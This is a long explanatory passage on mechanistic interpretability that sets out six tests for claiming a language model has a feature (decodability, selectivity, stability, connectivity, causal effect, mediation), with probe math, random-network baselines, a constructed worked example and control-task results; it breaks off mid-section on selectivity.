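# Six Tests for Claiming That a Model Has a Feature: Decodability, Selectivity, Stability, Connectivity, Causal Effect and Mediation

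## What it means to claim that a model has a feature

In research on neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that shows up in a network's internal numbers, such as a noun being plural, a text being in French, or a statement being true. Researchers often report that a model "has a feature" for such a property and point to where in the model they found it. Most of these reports come from mechanistic interpretability, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines as the field that tries to understand neural networks by reverse-engineering their internal computations. The phrase "has a feature" covers several claims of very different strength, and a researcher can have excellent evidence for one and none for the others.

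### Activations, logits and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position also has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. Attention, one of the two main components of a layer, can also bring in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens. This is how information about whether a subject is singular or plural can reach a verb several words later.

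After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get the probability of a token, the model takes the exponential of its logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. When one compares two tokens a and b, that sum cancels:

log( p(a) / p(b) ) = logit(a) − logit(b)

The right-hand side is the logit difference. After "The keys to the cabinet", the natural pair to compare is "are" and "is". If the logit difference is 0, the two are equally likely, and if it is 2, "are" is about 7.4 times as likely as "is". Interpretability researchers like this quantity because it isolates the choice between two words from the rest of the model's prediction. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), for example, scores a component by copying its output from one prompt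 into another and measuring how far the logit difference moves towards its value on the first prompt.

The idea that features correspond to directions goes back at least to 2020. *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* traces the field's foundations to *Zoom In*, a paper in which Chris Olah's team at OpenAI made three claims that they themselves labelled speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. The current version of the first claim is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

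h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation on input x, each ρ is the value of one property of x, and each w is the direction along which that property adds to the activation.

A layer may hold more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a readout along one of them can also pick up other features. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and grammatical number adds along (1, 0) while tense adds along (0.6, 0.8). A readout along (1, 0) returns number plus 0.6 times tense. A readout along (1, −0.75) returns number alone, because it is at right angles to the tense direction. So the best direction for reading a property need not be the direction along which the model writes it, and people use "the feature direction" for both.

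Not everyone thinks hidden directions are the right unit of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that a network's neurons are mostly interpretable as they are. This dispute affects where to look for features more than what counts as evidence for them. A neuron is also a direction, along a single coordinate axis, so a claim about what it represents needs the same support as a claim about any other direction.

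Researchers get candidate directions in two main ways. The first starts with two labelled groups of inputs, such as sentences with singular subjects and sentences with plural subjects. Researchers either average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation, and use its weights as the direction.

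The second way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h = b + Dz + e

Here b is a constant, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, z contains how strongly each direction is active (its entries are the SAE's latents), and e is whatever the reconstruction misses. Training keeps e small and most entries of z at zero, without specifying which properties to look for. A person or another language model labels the latents afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each is most active. Labelled contrasts start from a chosen property, so only the direction is in doubt, but with an SAE the label is in doubt too. There is also reason not to treat a dictionary entry as a discovery in its own right, because Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved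 from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who has a candidate direction and reports that the model has a feature for X may mean only that information about X is present in the activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on held-out data. This result supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12. But the model may never use that information, so the result doesn't support the claim that the model represents sentiment there, let alone that layer 12 computes it.

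They may mean, more specifically, that this direction carries X. This is a stronger claim than saying that X is present, but the difference is easy to overlook because a probe produces a direction along with its accuracy score. If two coordinates both vary with X, many weighted mixtures of them will predict X about equally well, and the data alone may not favour one. Shi and colleagues note more generally that one can sometimes decode the values of features even when one cannot identify the underlying directions from the activations.

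A stronger reading is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. An example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, shows that the usual descriptions of a feature do little to establish this. Inhibiting one feature changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting another doesn't change the answer. Yet both features look responsible for the answer when judged by their descriptions. They activate on the word "green", on the same token of the same prompt, in similar middle layers. The texts that activate them most strongly are alike, and the output tokens they promote are all related to green.

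Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found the same gap at scale in four pairs of models and SAEs. They predicted whether removing a single latent would push the output up or down. Predictions from the model's gradients (the local slope of the output with respect to the latent) had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from linear probes had the right sign in 17–35%, which is worse than chance.

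The final claim is that the label X is right. A model may use a direction that actually represents something that tends to occur with X. A label can also be right about when a direction is active but wrong about what it does. For example, a latent that is active on recipes does not necessarily make the model write recipes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) draws this distinction for labels based on the contexts where a latent fires most strongly.

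Evidence for use therefore doesn't settle the label, and a well-chosen label doesn't establish use.

### The older debate about brains

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument for much longer about when a neural response "represents" something in the world. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence in that debate under four headings: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They explain these with an experiment in which a participant sees apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record brain activity. The property of interest, s, is ripeness, r is the neural response, and n is any other property, such as colour.

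Decodability, selectivity and stability can be defined in information theory. The entropy H of a variable measures uncertainty about it, and the mutual information I between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

- Sensitivity is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- Specificity is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variation that ripeness explains.
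- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It equals 1 when colour explains nothing about the response beyond what ripeness already explains.

Pohl and colleagues use the apples to show how a confound (another property that varies together with the one of interest) can mislead. In an example with invented numbers, half the apples are ripe, four in five ripe apples are red, four in five unripe apples are green, and the neural response copies the colour. The response removes about 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness, so its sensitivity to ripeness is 0.28. An experimenter who never considered colour would see a real, repeatable relation and might claim to have found a response to ripeness. That claim fails when the analysis accounts for colour, because among apples of the same colour the response carries no information about ripeness, and its invariance to colour is zero.

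Functionality means that the brain uses the information. Pohl and colleagues argue that correlations cannot establish use, because use implies causality. For example, activity could spill over from a region that guides the participant's choice into a neighbouring region. The neighbour's activity would then predict both the ripeness of the apple and the decision to eat it, without affecting that decision. The best evidence comes from changing the neural response directly while keeping the stimulus the same. In one classic experiment, electrical stimulation of motion-sensitive neurons biased the reported direction of motion towards the direction to which those neurons responded most strongly.

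The dispute over number in the parietal cortex shows that there can be strong evidence that a representation is used while its label remains in doubt. Magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impairs people's ability to process how many things are present, and inactivating number-sensitive parietal neurons in monkeys disrupts behaviour that depends on number. But the region may represent a mixture of number and size. One imaging study found that the number to which parietal responses are tuned shifts with the size of the items, and another found overlapping areas that respond both to number and to the physical size of printed numerals. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the evidence could be reconciled if the neurons become tuned to number specifically only when the task calls for it.

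They also argue that information about a stimulus cannot increase along a chain of processing. A sophisticated enough decoder can already read object category from early visual areas. Later processing changes the form of this information, making responses more specific to the category and less dependent on details such as orientation. The same reasoning applies to a language model, where the tokens of a sentence already contain everything the layers will extract from them. Showing that information is present is therefore an easy test to pass, and much depends on how simple the decoder is.

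Pohl and colleagues set no general order for testing their four dimensions and note that few studies cover all four. They also offer the framework as a starting point for studying artificial networks, which are in some ways easier to study because a researcher can record every coordinate, inspect every weight and rerun the same input with one number changed.

### Six tests

Six established kinds of test bear on the four claims about a model's feature. They come from separate lines of work, and this report orders them roughly from observing a model to intervening on it.

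| Question | Usual measurement | Mistaken explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodability:** can a simple readout predict the property from the activation? | Accuracy of a probe on held-out inputs, compared with a baseline that ignores the activation | The apparent pattern is chance, and the activation holds no usable information about the property |
| **Selectivity:** does the candidate follow this property and not its companions? | Response when the property and its confounds vary separately; the probe's score on arbitrary labels | A confound, or memorisation by the probe, produced the good score |
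| **Stability:** does the same candidate come back when one repeats the fit? | Similarity of directions across random seeds and samples of data | The direction is an accident of one training run or one dataset |
| **Connectivity:** do earlier parts of the model write to the direction, and do later parts read from it? | Weights into and out of the direction; links in a graph of features | The direction is a pattern in the data with no place in the model's wiring |
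| **Causal effect:** does changing the value along the direction change the output? | Shift in the logit difference after ablation or steering, compared with matched controls | The direction accompanies the output without influencing it, or any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| **Mediation:** does the property normally affect the output through this direction? | Share of the property's effect that passes through the direction when one swaps its value between inputs | The direction can move the output, but in ordinary use the property acts by another route |

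Other papers divide the subject differently. Shi and colleagues' survey has six levels of claim, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) has five stages, and *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) has four rungs.

Decodability is evidence that a feature is present, and selectivity is the main evidence that its label is correct. The second measurement of selectivity uses Hewitt and Liang's idea, described in *Probes and Validity*, of giving each word type a random label and training the same probe to predict those labels. A probe that also does well on this control task has enough capacity to memorise words, so its score on the real property is weaker evidence for the feature.

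Stability helps show whether this particular direction deserves attention. *Understanding Language Models 2* warns that if two SAEs trained on the same activations learn materially different dictionaries, an explanation based on one of them may reflect little more than its random initialisation. A candidate that fails this test is not necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that directions that do not recur individually tend to lie in a shared low-dimensional region that does recur, so the region may be real even though the choice of axes within it was arbitrary.

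Connectivity means evidence that earlier parts of the model write to the direction and that later parts read from it. A direction that no later part reads cannot affect the output, however well it tracks the property. Some of this evidence comes from the weights, without running the model on any text. For instance, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to describe SAE latents, including which vocabulary tokens a latent's direction would promote.

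The last two tests, causal effect and mediation, both involve intervening on the model and are the most likely to cause confusion. Ablation removes a direction's contribution or fixes it at a constant. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Either can show that the output responds, provided it is compared with a matched control, which is an intervention of the same size, place or activity that lacks the claimed content. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature causal only if its effect is large enough, is specific to the target concept and exceeds the effects of controls, which include latents that fire equally often.

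According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), even a well-controlled effect shows only what a manipulation does, and explaining the unmodified computation takes further evidence. Mediation provides some of that evidence. A mediator is an internal quantity through which a change in the input affects the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys much of interpretability in these terms. The characteristic experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as patching, which replaces the candidate mediator's value on one input with its value on another. Because the model itself produces the new value, the experiment stays closer to ordinary operation than a large artificial change does.

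### A constructed example

It is hard to tell whether a test has given the wrong result on a real model, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The following example therefore uses a hypothetical model with made-up numbers, and we know every fact about it from the start.

An activation at the position just before a verb has 768 coordinates. The property of interest, z, is the grammatical number of the subject. It is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the two are equally common. Four of the coordinates are candidates for "the number feature".

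| Coordinate | Value on a natural input | Weight in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | z plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 2 |
| h₂ | exactly z | 0 |
| h₃ | c, a confound that equals z in 90% of ordinary sentences | 1 |
| h₄ | 0 on every natural input | 4 |

The other 764 coordinates have weight 0. The logit difference between the plural and the singular form of the verb is

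L = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + 1h₃ + 4h₄ + z

One can think of c as the grammatical number of the noun nearest to the verb. It usually matches the number of the subject, z, but in "The keys to the cabinet" the subject "keys" is plural (z = +1) and the nearest noun "cabinet" is singular (c = −1). If the noise on that sentence is −0.2, then h₁ is 0.8 and L = 1.6 + 0 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1.6, which makes "are" about five times as likely as "is".

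The final z in the formula represents a path that bypasses this layer at this position. Such paths are common in transformers. The subject's token has its own residual stream, and an attention component in a later layer can carry the number from there to the verb without passing it through the 768 coordinates.

The fourth coordinate has the largest weight, but it is always zero on natural text. It is a dormant direction, meaning one that changes the output when someone intervenes on it but hardly varies on natural inputs.

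## Decodability: evidence from probes

A researcher studying the constructed model from the outside doesn't know the weights in the formula for L. The usual first step is to use a probe to find out which parts of the activation predict whether the subject is singular or plural. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because a probe measures each layer without influencing the model.

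### How to train and score a probe

For grammatical number, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect sentences and label each one 0 for a singular subject or 1 for a plural subject.
2. Run the model on every sentence and save the activation at one layer and one token position, such as the position just before the verb. The model's own weights stay frozen.
3. Set some sentences aside for testing. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, used a random 80% of each dataset for training and kept the other 20%.
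4. Fit the probe to the activations and labels of the training sentences.
5. Score its predictions on the sentences set aside.

The third step matters because activations have so many coordinates. When there are more coordinates than training sentences, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the training sentences means very little.

The most common probe is logistic regression. It turns an activation h into a probability

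p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

The sum is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The last term penalises large weights (L2 regularisation). The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss to train a probe that predicts whether a sentence is grammatical from the activation at its last token, and tunes α on a separate set of sentences.

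The same α can be a heavy penalty in one model and a negligible one in another because the scale of activations differs between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that activations for texts with the same label had an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model. One remedy is to rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

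The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out sentences that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the threshold between the two labels, but the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen plural example a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the constructed example, we can score each of the four coordinates alone, with the threshold at 0.

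| Coordinate | Accuracy | AUROC | Weight in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 97.7% | 0.998 | 2 |
| h₂ | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 90% | 0.90 | 1 |
| h₄ | 50% | 0.5 | 4 |

The first coordinate gives the wrong answer only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations, or 1, in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time. The third is wrong whenever the confound differs from the subject's number, and the fourth is always 0, so it carries no information. Ranking the candidates by score would put h₂ first, even though it has no effect on the output, and the coordinate with the largest weight last.

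### Why two probes can return different directions

The main alternative to logistic regression is the difference between the class means μ₁ and μ₀, which needs no training:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Some papers call this the mass-mean direction. Logistic regression also takes into account how the activations vary within each class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same within-class covariance Σ, then with enough data it converges to the direction

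w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

also known as the Fisher discriminant. The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

The earlier two-coordinate superposition example shows how much this can matter. Number z (±1) adds along (1, 0), and tense adds along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that tense t is also ±1, is unrelated to number, and contributes with strength 2. The activation is then (z + 1.2t, 1.6t). Tense averages out within each class, so the difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction along which the model writes number. But a readout along (1, 0) returns z + 1.2t, which always has the sign of the tense, so it classifies only half of the sentences correctly. Logistic regression finds (1, −0.75), which cancels the tense and gets every sentence right. *The Geometry of Truth* uses a hypothetical truth feature to show the same thing, that a direction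 can classify better while being a less accurate estimate of the feature's direction.

In real models, pairs of directions range from near agreement to near independence. The cosine between two directions measures their agreement, and is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) predicts whether a model will follow its system instructions or the user's when the two conflict, and finds a mean absolute cosine of 0.069 between the two kinds of probe. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports mean cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models. The mean was 0.80 for honesty in one of them, where the two classes overlapped more.

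Sadeghi and Becker moved gradually from a probe direction to the difference of means by increasing λ in (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means than the best probes were.

Two probes with equal scores can differ in their effect on the model, so a score alone doesn't show which direction is the feature. *The Geometry of Truth* added probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far this moved the model's answers towards those it gives for true statements. For probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction closed 77% of the gap in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic regression direction closed 13%, although their accuracies on the test statements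 were very similar. The discrepancy was much smaller in the 70B model, where the figures were 58% and 55%.

### What to compare the score with

A score of 80% means little without a baseline. The lowest baseline is chance, or the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. If 70% of the sentences have singular subjects, always guessing "singular" gives 70% accuracy.

A probe that beats chance shows only that the activation contains something related to the label, which could be a superficial property of the text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* therefore trained a second classifier on surface features of the prompts alone. The paper's best activation probe scored 0.97, 17 points better than that classifier, and the paper treats this difference as the result.

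Raw token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, are a stricter baseline. The word "keys" is plural in any sentence, so a probe can read its number from the embedding. If a probe on the embeddings does as well as a probe on layer 12, the score gives no evidence that the first twelve layers computed the feature. The comparison is more informative when the relevant word is not at the probed position, as when a verb is probed for the number of a subject several tokens earlier, because the layers then have to move the information to that position.

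Researchers can also run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with a network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can make the inputs easier to separate, so a probe that improves with depth is not necessarily measuring anything the network learned.

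### Plausible findings in random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At the conventional significance threshold, some components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant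 after a correction for multiple tests. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

Other methods have the same problem. The paper cites reports of visual explanations that still look sensible when the model's weights are randomised, SAEs that find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers, and circuit searches that return explanations for random networks. Some of these methods are causal, so replacing probes with interventions is not in itself a safeguard.

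The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. One makes B random versions of the network, runs the whole analysis on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

Twenty random versions are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers applied the test with B = 100 to three commonly probed properties.

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The gap did grow in later layers.
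- **Part of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Location of places in Pythia-160m.** Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on the embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained model ended clearly above the random baseline.

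The sentiment result is possible because a random embedding table still gives every word its own vector, so the average over a review reflects how often each word appears in it. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews, even if the network has learned nothing about the word.

If a trained model does no better than a random one, the property may still be perfectly decodable from both. Comparing with chance tests whether the information is present, while comparing with untrained networks tests whether training put it there or made it easier to read. For example, part of speech is present in BERT's early layers, as the paper points out, but much of that information comes from the words themselves.

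*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should state what quantity the claim is about, report the uncertainty, and test the claim against specific alternatives. Besides full randomisation, these include randomising a single block of the network, shuffling the labels, and using a checkpoint from partway through training. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. For probes, this would often mean reporting a range of directions. The paper calls the test against random networks a low bar, and passing it doesn't show that the model uses the property.

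### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists train the same kind of classifier on brain activity and call this decoding. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

Their reconstruction of the case for the dictum is fair and quite persuasive. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode those patterns. A neuron that receives many inputs can be thought of, roughly, as computing a weighted sum of them, as a linear classifier does, so it could read whatever a linear classifier can read in one step. Supporters of the dictum already reject complex non-linear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain could not.

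Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well. They will use any weighted sum that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses that sum. For example, most neurons in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues, whom they cite, decoded motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT. A decoder can also miss information that is present. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of a region in the macaque brain, although recordings of single neurons there show that identity is strongly represented.

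One response is to require that the decoded information also predict behaviour. If a decoder does better on trials where a participant answers correctly, the participant is more likely to be using the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as some evidence, but not as sufficient, because activity can predict behaviour without affecting it, as in the earlier example of spillover between brain regions.

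Part of the trouble in neuroscience comes from the scanner, which averages over many neurons at once. Research on language models doesn't have that problem, but the argument about greed still applies in full. In one respect the dictum looks better for transformers, because their layers read the residual stream through weighted sums, so a later layer could read a linearly decodable property in a single step. But the dictum also requires that some later layer does read it, and no later layer reads h₂ in the constructed example.

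### Properties that the task did not need

An early experiment tested whether trained networks contain such unused information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built versions of the training data in which a linguistic property never varied. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer.

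Afterwards they trained probes to tell past from present tense, using new sentences that contained both. In a network that sums word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.4% when it had been trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. For subject number (singular or plural) in a recurrent network, the corresponding accuracies were 78.9% and 81.5%. The probes could read the property about equally well whether or not it had varied in the network's training data.

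Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy in the first network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Again, whether tense had varied in training made no difference (61.4% without variation, 61.3% with it).

These results have some weaknesses. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they don't strictly measure linear decodability, and the networks were much simpler than transformers. The automatic method for labelling tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-tense data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by using a synthetic task. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at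 random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity tends to keep information it doesn't need.

They add that a negative result may be more informative than a positive one. This is partly right, because if no reasonable probe can find a property, a later layer probably can't use it at that position either. But as the face-identity example shows, a failed probe rules out only the kinds of readout that someone has tried.

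### When regularisation changes the answer

Ravichander and colleagues found information that the network did not need. A probe can also return a direction that does not influence the output even when the model does use the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the fitting procedure alone can cause this.

The study examines regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights with the smallest squared prediction error. Ridge regression minimises the same error plus a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². The baseline is distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by training directly on the results of interventions rather than on decodability.

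The first setting is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are the belief state. A small transformer with four layers and 64 coordinates had already learned to predict the sequences, and earlier work had shown that linear probes recover the belief state from its activations almost perfectly. This setting is useful because one can calculate the correct output for any belief state.

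The test is an intervention. One chooses a new belief, edits the activation so that the probe's reading changes to that belief, and compares the model's output with the correct one. The intervention loss is the average squared difference:

intervention loss = E‖ỹ − g(f + δf)‖²

Here f is the original value, δf is the intended change, g gives the correct output for any value, and ỹ is what the model outputs after the edit.

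The second setting is the language model Llama-2-7B. The researchers fitted probes for people's birth years, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and the 4,096 coordinates at layer 8 on the last token of the name. They summarised the model's answer as its expected decade, an average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by their probabilities. For the intervention, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second person's. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the resulting expected decade and the second person's true decade.

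| Setting and method | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Markov model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

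In both settings, OLS predicted best but performed worst under intervention. On Llama, its loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

To see why, describe the activations in terms of their principal components, which are directions along which the values are uncorrelated with each other. The probe's weight on each component is then

w = cov / (σᵥ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target in the sample, σᵥ² is its variance, and n is the number of examples. OLS is the case λ = 0. A component with no real relation to the target still has some covariance with it by luck, typically about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σᵥ² gives an OLS weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

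Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has standard deviation 1, and two components unrelated to the target have standard deviations 1 and 0.001. Their typical OLS weights are 0.011 and 11, so the probe's direction is almost entirely the second component. This is hard to detect from the prediction error, because the large weight multiplies tiny values and each component changes the prediction by only about 0.011. With λ = 10,000, the best penalty on Llama, the weights shrink to about 0.005 and 0.00001.

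An ordinary held-out test would catch this problem on Llama but not on the Markov model. On Llama, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the Markov model, OLS predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than ridge, yet intervening along its direction still had no effect. The main Markov analysis used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so the unwanted covariance can't be sampling noise, and Emneby and colleagues do not settle where it comes from. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight.

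They also checked whether many components that have no effect individually might have one together. They used DAS to search the space spanned by the 100 components with the largest OLS weights on Llama and found no direction that changed the output. The top component on Llama had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, but the ridge direction had little weight on it, so ridge does not succeed just by picking whatever varies most.

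The evidence against OLS is stronger than the evidence for ridge. The researchers chose λ by its intervention loss, so the ridge probe was selected for doing well on the causal test. But they chose from only about a dozen candidates, each fitted for prediction alone, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The probe's 26° angle to DAS is therefore hard to explain by selection. Even the best ridge probe only halved the loss on Llama, although DAS, which was trained on that loss, did little better. The theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic, and the experiments include only one large language model.

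Regularisation also can't help when the unused direction varies as much as the used one. In the constructed example, OLS puts all its weight on h₂ because h₂ equals z. As λ grows, the weights on h₁, h₂ and h₃ approach the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.8, which are their covariances with z. So even the most heavily regularised probe gives h₂ as much weight as h₁.

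## Selectivity: evidence against confounds and memorisation

In the constructed model, h₃ predicts the number of the subject with 90% accuracy only because it follows the nearest noun. On a real model, a large probe can also score well by memorising which words are plural. Researchers use the word "selectivity" for checks against both problems, and it means something different in each case:

- Probe selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels.
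- Feature selectivity is a feature's response to inputs that have the property, compared with its response to similar inputs that lack it.

A candidate can do well on one and badly on the other. (Some researchers also call an intervention selective when it spares other tasks, which is a question about causal effects.)

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task has 45 possible labels, such as "plural noun" or "adverb". For the control task, they randomly assigned one of these labels to each distinct word, with roughly the same label frequencies as in the real data. A word keeps its assigned label in every sentence, so "keys" might always be labelled "adverb".

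Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them correctly only by identifying the word and memorising its label. This works on held-out sentences too, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. An ordinary held-out test therefore doesn't detect this kind of memorisation.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
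| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Its low selectivity means that it could have reached 97.3% on the real task largely by memorising words, but doesn't prove that it did. The low selectivity also doesn't mean that ELMo lacks information about part of speech, since the linear probe was almost as accurate on the same activations.

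The errors suggest that the extra capacity did some harm. The larger probe more often labelled a singular proper noun as plural when it ended in -s, like "Systems" in a company's name. Hewitt and Liang guess that the probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that ELMo had not assigned.

They also tried several ways to make the larger probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer worked, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not help consistently. Dropout randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative.

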